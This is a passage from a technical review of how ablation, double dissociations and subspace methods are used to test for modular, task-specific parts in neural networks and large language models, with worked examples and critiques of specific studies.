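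Without a penalty on dispensable weights, the kept weights only partly preserved their rule. With a mild penalty, about as many weights were kept, but they preserved the rule much better. With a penalty five times as strong, far fewer weights were enough to come close to the intact network's accuracy. The sparser networks therefore had small parts that could nearly carry out a rule on their own.

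Accuracy on the other rules fell, which Shi and colleagues regard as evidence of selectivity. But each rule has its own output neurons, and they applied the selection to the output weights too. A weight leading to the output for ab can't affect the output for a + b, so its score for a + b is zero and the test removes it. Multiplication would therefore lose its output connections even if both rules shared every hidden neuron. Leaving all the output weights in place would make the comparison fair. Shi and colleagues separately measured how concentrated influence is in the hidden layers, and that measurement doesn't have this problem.

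They also joined the parts in new ways. In one arrangement, the part for addition computed a + b, and the part for multiplication then multiplied the result by a. In another, two parts computed a² and ab, and the part for addition added them. Both arrangements reproduced a(a + b), and with the stronger penalties they were at least as accurate as the intact network computing it directly. The parts are therefore useful outside the setting in which the researchers found them. This doesn't show that the parts are separate, because one could also run the whole network twice, first to add and then to multiply.

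Shi and colleagues acknowledge that scoring one weight at a time may miss redundant routes, just as patching one neuron at a time can.

### A double dissociation without separate modules

Brain researchers have long used double dissociations to infer modules, but these patterns can also arise without separate modules. For example, if one patient can read concrete words such as "table" but not abstract ones such as "truth", and another shows the reverse, this suggests that different modules handle the two kinds of word. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced this pattern in an artificial network with no such modules.

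The network learned to turn a word's spelling into a list of features of its meaning. Forward connections carried activity from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections fed the meaning activity back to refine it. Damage to the forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains this difference by the fact that concrete words had more features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones.

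Invented numbers show how little separation this requires. Suppose abstract words get 80% of their accuracy from the forward connections and 20% from the recurrent ones, while concrete words get 40% and 60%. Damage that halves the contribution of one set of connections then costs:

| Connections damaged | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 40 | 20 |
| Recurrent | 10 | 30 |

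Both diagonal entries are the largest in their row and column, even though both kinds of word use both sets of connections. Only the size of the other entries, 20 and 10, shows that the connections are shared. One set produces a meaning and the other refines it, so the sets do have different jobs, but they aren't divided into one for reading abstract words and one for reading concrete words.

Bullinaria, who had studied the question with Chater, replied that Plaut's conclusion differs from theirs more in terminology than in substance. They had found only single dissociations in large enough networks that were fully distributed, meaning that no group of neurons has its own function. In very small networks, a single neuron can act as a module. On this view, Plaut's result is not a counterexample if the two sets of connections already count as parts with different functions.

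But Bullinaria also reports an exception, in which general damage to a distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Networks learn frequent words and regular words more robustly, so each group has one advantage, and either can be less impaired by the damage. He adds that finding a counterexample would settle the question, but failing to find one never can.

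Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, showed apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argued that they were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher damages such a network at random 1,000 times, and the difference between the losses on two tasks follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. About 23 of the damaged networks will then lose over 10 points more on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. Comparing one network from each group gives an apparent double dissociation.

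*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* reports a similar result in Plaut's type of network, where damage to either set of connections could make some models worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones. Testing the damaged networks on new words doesn't solve this problem, because the same lesion may have the same effect again. Damaging random sets of units is a better control if the researcher uses the spread of the results as well as their average. In the example, a difference of 10 points for a selected set is unremarkable, but a difference of 30 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

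Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal a system's structure, but he doesn't dismiss evidence from damage. Some patients can read real words but not invented ones, and even this single dissociation is hard to explain with certain network models. The value of a dissociation therefore depends on which explanations it rules out.

### Transistors that only one game needs

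Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the damage test on a system whose workings engineers know completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors that stopped only one game belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game, although the damage matrix could suggest that they are Donkey Kong or Space Invaders transistors. A transistor can be essential to one game merely because only that game uses its circuit when starting.

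The dissociations are real for these three games, but labelling a transistor as specific to one game is wrong. A fourth game might use the same circuit, and the transistor would then no longer appear specific. A damage matrix therefore supports specialisation only relative to the categories in its columns, and adding more categories is a direct way to test this.

Jonas and Kording accept that better-chosen tasks would help. If the processor repeated one mathematical operation at every step, damaging it could show which transistors perform that operation. They also accept that removing larger parts, such as a whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour, although they would not call this understanding. The comparison is also limited because a processor has far less redundancy than a brain, and a trained network usually loses accuracy gradually, whereas a game either starts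 or doesn't. These differences affect how often removing a single part matters, but a part can still be necessary for one task without being built for it.

### Compensation after damage

An undamaged score doesn't prove that the network normally works without the removed part. Suppose the correct answer gets a score of P + Q from two neurons, and Q, in a later layer, has the activation

Q = 2 − P if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

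Normally P is 2, so Q is 0 and P supplies the whole score. If a researcher ablates P, Q rises to 2 and the score stays the same, so the measured damage is zero even though the intact network relied entirely on P.

Backups can make a shared part look specialised. If arithmetic and Spanish both use part P, but only Spanish has a backup for it, removing P harms arithmetic and spares Spanish. If another shared part has a backup only for arithmetic, removing it has the opposite effect. Together, the two results form a double dissociation, even though both categories normally use both parts.

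Such compensation can be large and immediate. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the loss. Compensation can also come from a second mechanism that was already active before the damage, as may have happened in the double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues.

One check is to ablate P while holding later neurons at the activations they had in the intact network. Q then stays at 0 and the score falls to 0, which reveals P's usual contribution. Another is to remove parts together and calculate

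interaction = damage without both − damage without P − damage without Q

In the example, the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. A positive interaction shows that each part at least partly compensates for the loss of the other. Béna and Goodman also warn that single-lesion experiments can mislead researchers about causes, even when they find double dissociations. A large network has too many combinations of parts to test them all, but a researcher can test the pairs that matter most for the comparison.

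Networks can also recover by learning. Miao and Dobs retrained the network on faces and objects after removing its specialised filters. It regained its original accuracy on both tasks, even when the face and object filters stayed off during retraining. The trained network had depended on those filters, but a network of that design can learn to do both tasks without them. A capability removed by ablation may therefore return if training continues.

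The recovered function didn't simply move into the other task's filters. In networks that had relearned faces with the face filters off, removing the object filters harmed object recognition about as much as it had in the original network. When Miao and Dobs removed filters only at the start and let them learn again, those filters regained much of their original role. The face filters did so more fully if the network had to relearn both tasks at once. Miao and Dobs did not identify which filters took over when the original ones stayed off, so the recovered function could be in another specialised group or spread over many filters.

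## Modules that are not made of single neurons

Most damage tests remove whole neurons, filters or weights. If a network's parts are patterns across many neurons, these tests can make it look monolithic even though its functions are separable.

### Two neurons and two functions

Take an invented layer of two neurons that carries two quantities, a for arithmetic and b for Spanish:

neuron 1 = a + b

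neuron 2 = a − b

Later layers recover a as half the sum of the two activations and b as half their difference. If a is 4 and b is 2, the activations are 6 and 2. A researcher can remove either neuron, or remove the sum or the difference and leave the other as it was:

| Change | Activations | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 set to 0 | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
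| Neuron 2 set to 0 | 6, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum set to 0 | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference set to 0 | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |

Both neurons matter for both functions, so the two sets of important neurons have a Jaccard index of 1, and removing either neuron harms both functions. But removing the sum of their activations destroys a and leaves b intact, and removing the difference does the opposite, which is a complete double dissociation.

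The sum and the difference correspond to the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two diagonals of a graph with one neuron on each axis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with these diagonals, so each function has its own coordinate. The Jaccard index then falls from 1 to 0, although the network hasn't changed. High overlap between sets of neurons therefore doesn't prove that processing is monolithic.

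The neurons' own axes are still special in one respect, because a network applies its activation function to each neuron separately. This is the simple fixed function that turns a neuron's summed input into its output, and the choice of function can affect whether training produces specialised neurons.

### Fractional task variance

Yang and colleagues (2019) found a striking example in recurrent networks of 256 units. They trained each network on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as pointing towards a stimulus, remembering its direction or reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. A unit's task variance, TV, is the variance of its activity over the different stimuli of one task, measured without noise. To compare two tasks, they defined the fractional task variance of each unit as

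FTV(A, B) = [TV(A) − TV(B)] / [TV(A) + TV(B)]

A unit with variances of 0.09 in task A and 0.01 in task B has an FTV of 0.8. FTV is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. According to *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), a study of working memory in people and networks, a single peak around 0 in the distribution over all units means that most units have no preference, while peaks at both ends mean that each task has its own population of units.

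FTV has the same form as Béna and Goodman's specialisation score and, like that score, doesn't show how large the underlying values are. It also doesn't measure constant activity, so a unit that varies in task A and stays at 5 throughout task B has an FTV of 1, even if performance on task B depends on that 5.

Many of the networks developed clusters of units whose activity varied in the same few tasks. For instance, two tasks required the network to attend to one kind of stimulus and ignore another. Each task had its own group of units, and a third group was active in both. Removing one task's own group made the network fail that task, while removing the shared group impaired performance on every decision task.

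Whether clusters appeared depended mostly on the activation function. Yang and colleagues compared 256 combinations of settings. More than 80% of networks had over five clusters when they used softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), whose output is always positive, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. About 80% had only two, the fewest the clustering algorithm could return, when they used tanh, an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1, or a version of tanh without negative values. Yang and colleagues did not explain the difference, but they pointed out that linearly mixing the activity of a clustered network would make its clusters undetectable by any analysis of single units.

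### Motifs shared across tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks and examined how their activity changes over time. A dynamical motif is a pattern of change in activity that carries out one computation. For example, activity may settle anywhere on a ring of stable states, so that its position on the ring stores a direction. The networks used the same ring whether they had to respond in the remembered direction or the opposite one.

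To test whether two tasks share a motif, the researchers gradually changed the input that identifies the task from one task's value to the other's, and tracked the states where activity could settle. They counted a motif as shared if these states moved smoothly. A sudden jump doesn't prove that the motifs are separate, because the states might move smoothly along a different path between the two inputs.

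Removing a cluster of units mainly harmed the tasks that used its motif. The modules in these networks therefore correspond to steps, such as remembering a direction or giving a delayed response, and one task can use several. Networks nearly ten times as large still shared motifs, whereas the networks of Csordás and colleagues often duplicated work when they had free weights. This difference may be because the tasks here use the same inputs and outputs. The arithmetic networks also shared more when their tasks did so.

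Driscoll and colleagues also compared the stages of the tasks in a similarity matrix. The matrices of tanh networks had blocks much like those of the other networks, even though their units were less specialised. The matrices of trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled those of untrained ones, so the inputs alone don't explain the blocks. They concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these clusters don't correspond to single units.

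They suggest that motifs interfere least when they use directions at right angles. Two patterns are at right angles when the unit-by-unit products of their activations add up to zero. If activations can't be negative, this happens only when no unit is active in both patterns. Tanh allows negative activations, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can be at right angles while using the same units. Units with only positive activations could also share directions in this way by varying around a positive level, but a penalty on activity discourages this. The explanation is probably incomplete, because Yang and colleagues found few clusters even with a version of tanh that has no negative values. The removal experiments used a softplus network, so they didn't test the supposed clusters in tanh networks.

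Researchers can compare subspaces without depending on single neurons by measuring principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and it doesn't change when the axes are rotated. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* used principal angles on 20 networks trained on five tasks. While the networks received the signal indicating which task to perform, they used largely the same subspace for four tasks and a nearly perpendicular one for the fifth, which presents its options one after another and so requires memory. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) found that the brains of monkeys switching between three related tasks also used the same subspaces for information that several tasks needed.

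### Three kinds of transformation

Saha and colleagues turned the question of axes into a damage test. They multiply a layer's list of activations, h, by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The first block should serve function A and the second function B, while the residual keeps everything else. How much separation is possible depends on which matrices they allow:

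| Transformation | What it may do | What a block is |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the neurons | A set of neurons |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the axes | A subspace at right angles to the other blocks |
| Invertible | Also stretch and tilt the axes | A subspace at any angle to the other blocks |

Each kind includes the one above it as a special case. Tilting can separate patterns that no rotation can. Suppose arithmetic adds a × (1, 0) to the activity of two neurons and Spanish adds b × (1, 1). The patterns have a cosine of 0.71, and rotation doesn't change that, so no rotation can put each pattern on its own axis. Tilted axes can. If the first new coordinate is neuron 1 minus neuron 2 and the second is neuron 2, the coordinates equal a and b. For example, if a is 4 and b is 2, the activations are (6, 2) and the new coordinates are (4, 2). Setting the first coordinate to 0 and transforming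 back gives (2, 2), which is the Spanish contribution alone.

An invertible transformation can put any two different directions at right angles in this way, unless one is the reverse of the other. Geometric separation after such a transformation is therefore not evidence of modularity, which has to be tested by checking whether removing a block has selective effects. Saha and colleagues also limit the condition number, which is the matrix's largest stretch factor divided by its smallest.

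For recurrent networks, they train Q together with two simple linear outputs. One has to produce the correct answers to task A from z_A, and the other has to produce those to task B from z_B. The error to minimise is

error on A using z_A + error on B using z_B + penalty for breaking the rules of the transformation

This rewards each block for containing enough information for its task, but doesn't directly reward it for containing nothing else. The damage test comes afterwards. At every time step, the researchers transform the network's activity, set one block to zero, transform the activity back and let the network continue.

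### The double dissociation index

They summarise the damage as

DDI = smallest damage to a targeted task − largest damage to the other task

and count negative values as zero. Damage is the fall in accuracy. One experiment used ten tanh networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that specifies which to report. These are the average accuracies:

| Subspace removed | Motion | Colour |
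|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Accuracy falls by 36.4 and 31.4 points on the targeted tasks and by at most 3.6 points on the other task, so these averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. The index would be 1 if each removal took accuracy on its own task from 100% to 0% and did not lower accuracy on the other task. But guessing gives 50% accuracy here, so the index should not exceed about 0.37.

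The index is fairly strict, because it is positive only if every targeted loss exceeds every loss on the other task. The invented resource artefact, in which two sets from one pool produce what looks like a double dissociation, would score 0 because its smallest targeted loss is 30 points and its largest other loss is 50. But the invented reading network, in which both kinds of word use both sets of connections, would still score 0.10. Counting negative values as zero also discards information, since a score of 0 doesn't show whether the damage was slightly or completely unselective.

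In the motion and colour networks, sets of neurons and rotated subspaces scored near 0 at every size tested. Only invertible transformations gave a clear dissociation, and 15 of the 256 dimensions were enough for each function. Saha and colleagues also removed the direction that best predicted the motion evidence. That direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the evidence, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore contain a lot of information about a function without the network depending on it.

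Removing the residual lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the networks also did some processing that both tasks needed. The dissociation could arise because the tasks use different evidence, not because they use different computations. If a network adds up motion and colour evidence with the same mechanism, deleting the motion evidence would still harm only motion decisions.

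### Softplus and tanh networks

The main test used networks trained on 11 of the cognitive tasks, with either softplus or tanh. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with little in common. In one, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. With softplus, 74% of units had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5. With tanh, only 30% did. The double dissociation indices were:

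| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units selected by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces from an orthogonal transformation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces from an invertible transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for better sets of units in the tanh network raised its index only to 0.08. A researcher who removed only units would therefore conclude that the two tasks use the same parts of the network, but removing subspaces harms each task selectively. This supports the suggestion that tanh networks have parts that don't correspond to sets of units.

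An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the right direction, so random answers would be right 20% of the time. An index of 0.73 is therefore close to the highest expected if removal reduces a task to guessing. An index of 0.47 shows substantial but far from complete separation.

The method did not separate two tasks that used the same comparison with and without a delay, or two that used the same comparison with and without distracting stimuli. Even with the best settings for an invertible transformation, the index for these pairs was at most 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh. The search therefore does not separate every pair of tasks it is given.

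### Retrieval in vision and language models

For vision models, the two functions were content (the objects and their layout) and style (texture, colour and artistic rendering). Saha and colleagues rendered each of 800 photographs in 800 painting styles, which gave 640,000 training images. They trained Q to place images with the same content close together in one subspace and images with the same style close together in the other.

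They tested the subspaces on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. For each image, they found the 99 nearest images in each subspace and counted how many had the same style or content. The style ratio divides the share of style matches in the style subspace by the share in the content subspace, and the content ratio is defined the other way round. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the ratios were:

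| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other vision models showed a similar pattern, but the ResNet family had ratios close to 1 throughout. The separation in Swin-Base was also less complete than the ratios suggest. When only the nearest image was counted, the style subspace was still 69% as accurate as the content subspace at finding matching content.

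For language models, the functions were syntax and semantics. The researchers trained Q on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases, along with sentences that have the same grammatical structure but different words, and tested it on 627 other sentences. In Pythia-410M, with an invertible transformation, searching for a sentence with the same structure was only 6% as accurate in the semantic subspace as in the syntactic one. Searching for a paraphrase was 34% as accurate in the syntactic subspace as in the semantic one. When sets of neurons were used instead of subspaces, these figures were 67% and 84%.

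Shared words could explain part of this. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words. They report that sentences with the same structure rarely have the same word in the same position, but their examples, one about whales and one about dolphins, both contain "through", "their" and "when" in that order. A subspace that responds to such words could match sentences with the same structure without representing grammar more generally.

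The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measure retrieval. They show that two kinds of information are available in different subspaces. They didn't test whether removing the content subspace would impair object recognition and spare judgements of texture, which Saha and colleagues name as a natural next step. The style subspace also predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content subspace did, and the content subspace was better for higher areas, but this too is evidence about what information the subspaces contain.

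### Can the search create the separation?

A search over many transformations might find a division that the network doesn't itself use. Saha and colleagues ran several controls, but not in every experiment:

| Control | Motion and colour | 11 tasks | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on new data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to task performance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random transformations | Yes | No | No | No |
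| Shuffled answers or labels | Yes | No | One model | No |
| Functions that overlap | No | Yes | One model | No |
| Untrained network | No | No | No | No |

The controls for motion and colour are the most thorough. The learned transformations had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random transformations with exactly the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for transformations trained on shuffled answers. In Swin-Base, training on shuffled labels reduced the style and content ratios to about 1. The researchers found no double dissociation when they tried to separate images of digits by their exact content and by which digit they showed, as expected for functions that can't be independent.

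The tanh network's 0.47 has weaker support, because that experiment included neither random transformations nor shuffled answers. The procedure also favoured separation, because every 100 training steps it estimated how selective the damage was and kept the most selective version. The final scores come from new trials, so they don't just reflect memorised examples, but this selection could explain part of the advantage of flexible transformations.

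An untrained control matters most for the vision and language models. Similar inputs alone could produce the separation, as they can produce blocks in a similarity matrix, so training Q might separate out style or sentence structure even in a network that has learned nothing. Shuffled labels can't rule this out, because shuffling also removes the relation between the labels and the inputs. The same damage test wouldn't work on an untrained copy of the recurrent networks, because it would have no useful accuracy to lose.

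Retrieval results also call for caution because a transformation can stretch some directions more than others. If style changes a model's activity by 0.1 and content changes it by 1, stretching the style direction 100 times makes style dominate the distances between images, even though style may have little influence within the model itself. When Saha and colleagues varied the sizes of the subspaces, some transformations had condition numbers of around 10,000, meaning that they stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. The orthogonal results avoid this problem because rotations don't stretch any direction.

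Even selective damage can be an artefact of tilted axes. Suppose neuron 1 responds to the stimulus in task A but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 affects the output, and its activation is 0 throughout task A. Take the coordinates

z_A = neuron 1

z_B = neuron 2 − neuron 1

On task A, the activations (3, 0) become the coordinates (3, −3). Setting z_A to 0 and transforming back gives activations of (0, −3). Neuron 2 has changed from 0 to −3, which may make the answer wrong. On task B, neuron 1 has an activation of 0, so removing z_A changes nothing. The removal can therefore harm only task A, even though the intact network didn't use neuron 1 for either task.

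Random transformations would rarely produce this arrangement, so their low scores don't rule it out in a trained one. Researchers can look for it by checking whether the activity after removal resembles any activity the intact network produces. In the example, an activation of −3 in neuron 2 during task A would reveal the problem.

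## Overlap and damage in large language models

The results of recent studies of large language models seem to conflict on whether different kinds of task rely on different parts of the model. Han and colleagues conclude that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on largely distinct neurons. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that languages and computer code have their own neurons but academic subjects don't. Hanna and colleagues looked for a set of components common to different language skills and found little sign of one. These studies differ in their categories, profiles, thresholds and models, so the conflict may be smaller than their conclusions suggest.

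### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues chose four domains that different networks in the human brain handle. Eight of their tasks test language, mainly English grammar, and 20 test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. They assigned tasks to domains based on what is known about each brain network, though many of the tasks have no direct brain data.

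The six models have 24 to 123 billion weights and come from four families. A task counted for a model only if the model preferred the right continuation on both prompts in at least 60% of the task's pairs, where guessing would give 25%. These are the average Jaccard indices between tasks:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% |
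| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% |

Each profile contains the top 0.1% of a model's neurons, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.05%. Tasks from different domains overlap by 3.0%, which is low beside the 12.9% for tasks from the same domain but about 60 times chance. In a model with two million neurons, each profile would contain 2,000 of them. Two random profiles would share about 2 neurons, two tasks from different domains about 117, and two tasks from the same domain about 457. Profiles from different domains are therefore largely distinct, as Han and colleagues report, but still clearly related. Tasks from the same domain also have mostly different neurons, and without a reliability ceiling it is unclear how high their overlap could be.

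The chance level of 0.05% is somewhat too low, because the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. If every profile lay in the same tenth of the network, chance would be about 0.5%, only a sixth of the observed 3.0%. Location alone would explain 3.0% only if all the profiles fit into the same 2% or so of the neurons, roughly one layer. Tasks from different domains therefore almost certainly share some neurons for other reasons. The shared neurons might do work that many tasks need, such as turning a decision into the right next word.

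The researchers also grouped the tasks without using the domain labels. They linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most, then used hierarchical clustering to divide the graph into four clusters. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the four domains was 0.78, so the two groupings largely match. Since the researchers fixed the number of clusters at four, the result doesn't show that the tasks naturally form four groups.

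The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between models. Random noise would not produce such agreement, but similarities among the prompts could, because all the models received the same prompts.

### Related tasks and shared templates

Formal reasoning accounts for 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs (66%). If each domain were weighted equally, the average within-domain overlap would be 11.4% instead of 12.9%.

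Many pairs of tasks within a domain are also close variants. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four tasks, each written once in symbols ("132 - 129 =") and once in words. Three of the code tasks isolate patterns, such as loops, that also occur in two mixed code tasks. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these".

These variants could raise the average considerably. Of the 190 pairs in formal reasoning, 63 combine two arithmetic tasks, two logic tasks or two code tasks. If these 63 pairs had an average overlap of 30%, the other 127 would need to average only 6.4% to produce the reported 14.2%. Han and colleagues report that different types of task in one domain, such as arithmetic and code, overlap substantially more than tasks from different domains. Close variants therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but separate averages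 for these pairs and the rest would show how much the variants contribute.

Variants also affect the permutation test, which gave p < 0.0001 for the difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap. The test shuffled the domain labels of individual tasks. If it had kept variants together, the result might well still have been significant with 46 tasks, but the p-value would probably have been larger.

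Tasks can also share a template. Seven of the nine physical tasks begin with the same question, show two solved examples and end with an unsolved one, so 21 of the 36 pairs within physical reasoning share this template. Neurons that respond only to the template should cancel out. But a neuron that compares the unsolved example with the two solved ones could activate differently on the two prompts, and it would then appear in the profiles of all seven tasks. Such a neuron would help choose between two labels in any subject, not just physical reasoning.

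Three of the social tasks use a similar template with two solved examples. Comparing these three with the seven physical tasks would give 21 pairs that share a format but not a domain. If these pairs overlapped about as much as the physical tasks overlap with each other, format would be the more likely explanation for both. Physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7%, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

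Format could also explain some of the separation between language and reasoning. The grammar tasks are mostly unfinished sentences, whereas many of the reasoning tasks are questions that specify a form of answer. The average overlap of 1.0% between language and the other domains may partly reflect this difference.

### Prompt similarity and GPT-2

Han and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompts could explain the overlap. They measured prompt similarity in four ways and clustered the tasks by each measure. They then used regression to estimate how much more two tasks from the same domain overlap than two from different domains when their prompts are equally similar. These are the results, with the remaining difference in standard deviations of overlap:

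| Measure of prompt similarity | What it compares | Adjusted Rand index | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Words, with more weight on rare ones | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| GloVe | Average of the words' meanings | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| SBERT | Meanings of whole sentences | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | The numbers with which one of the models represents each token before any processing | 0.04 | 0.42 |

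Neuron overlap recovered the domains better than any of the other measures, with an index of 0.78. The same-domain difference also stayed statistically significant under every control. With the SBERT control, however, it was only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with at least 0.68 in each of the six models before any correction. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, but they suggest that similar meaning could account for much of the same-domain difference.

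The SBERT control may also remove too much, since social tasks can't avoid resembling one another in meaning. But none of the four measures captures what changes between the two prompts of a pair, and the profiles depend on this change. For example, three of the four logic tasks replace "right" with "wrong", so they might overlap because of this shared substitution even if the network solves them differently.

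As another control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million weights. It got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts.

Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. The difference in GPT-2 was 0.37 standard deviations, or 0.17 without the language tasks. The researchers conclude that the modular pattern depends on the ability to solve the tasks and doesn't come from the data or the method. The paper also calls GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker than that of any large model, but its own figures don't support this, since 0.37 is more than half of 0.68.

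Besides failing the reasoning tasks, GPT-2 is much smaller than the large models and was not trained to follow instructions, which many of the prompts contain. The top 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37 neurons, so changing a few of them can alter the overlap substantially. For the large models, the researchers kept only tasks that the model could do, but they applied no such filter to GPT-2. If GPT-2 barely distinguishes the two prompts of a pair, its attribution scores may be mostly noise, and noisy profiles overlap less whether or not the network is modular. Untrained copies of the large models would be a better control for the inputs, because they would have the same design and number of neurons.

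### Damage within and across domains

The overlap results are therefore open to several explanations, which makes the damage test more important. To test whether the neurons for addition also matter for a logic task, Han and colleagues ran the model on a logic prompt. They gave the addition neurons the activations that these neurons have on the alternative version of that logic prompt. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The falls for each domain were:

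| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

In every row, the first value is the largest. Removing a domain's neurons harms performance in that domain more than it harms performance in the others, and more than removing other domains' neurons does. This is the pattern of a double dissociation. It is weakest for social reasoning, where neither comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

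The average of 25.9 points again comes mainly from formal reasoning. If all four domains counted equally, it would be 19.1 points. The researchers left out the damage that a task's neurons do to that same task, so the result isn't a direct consequence of how they selected the neurons. But they kept close variants of the same task, and neurons selected for symbolic addition, for example, will naturally affect verbal addition.

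The type of ablation has a large effect on these numbers. Giving neurons their activations from the alternative prompt supplies information that favours the wrong answer. The resulting loss can therefore be greater than the loss from simply removing the neurons' contribution. Han and colleagues compared three types of ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. These are the falls in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain:

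| Domain | Alternative prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Mean or zero ablation of one domain's neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by at most 0.7 points, so the damage was still selective. But ablating the neurons selected for one physical reasoning task lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by only 1.8 to 3.7 points, so the model could do those tasks nearly as well without them. These neurons can clearly influence the answer, but most of the ability seems to lie elsewhere in the model, or other parts seem able to replace them.

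Like the profiles, ablation with the alternative prompt can't detect shared steps that the two prompts activate equally, even if every domain needs them.

In one example of free writing, Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the answer was physically correct but contained grammatical errors. When they instead set the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero, the answer was grammatical but the physics was wrong. The example illustrates the dissociation, but it covers only one question and one model.

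### Widening the selection

The researchers chose 5% for the writing example because 0.1% was too few for a visible effect. Their tests at four thresholds show how much this choice matters. The overlaps here are averages over all six models, while the damage figures, in percentage points, are for Qwen2.5-32B with each domain counting equally:

| Selected neurons | Overlap within | Overlap across | Chance level | Damage within | Damage across | Damage ratio |
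|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

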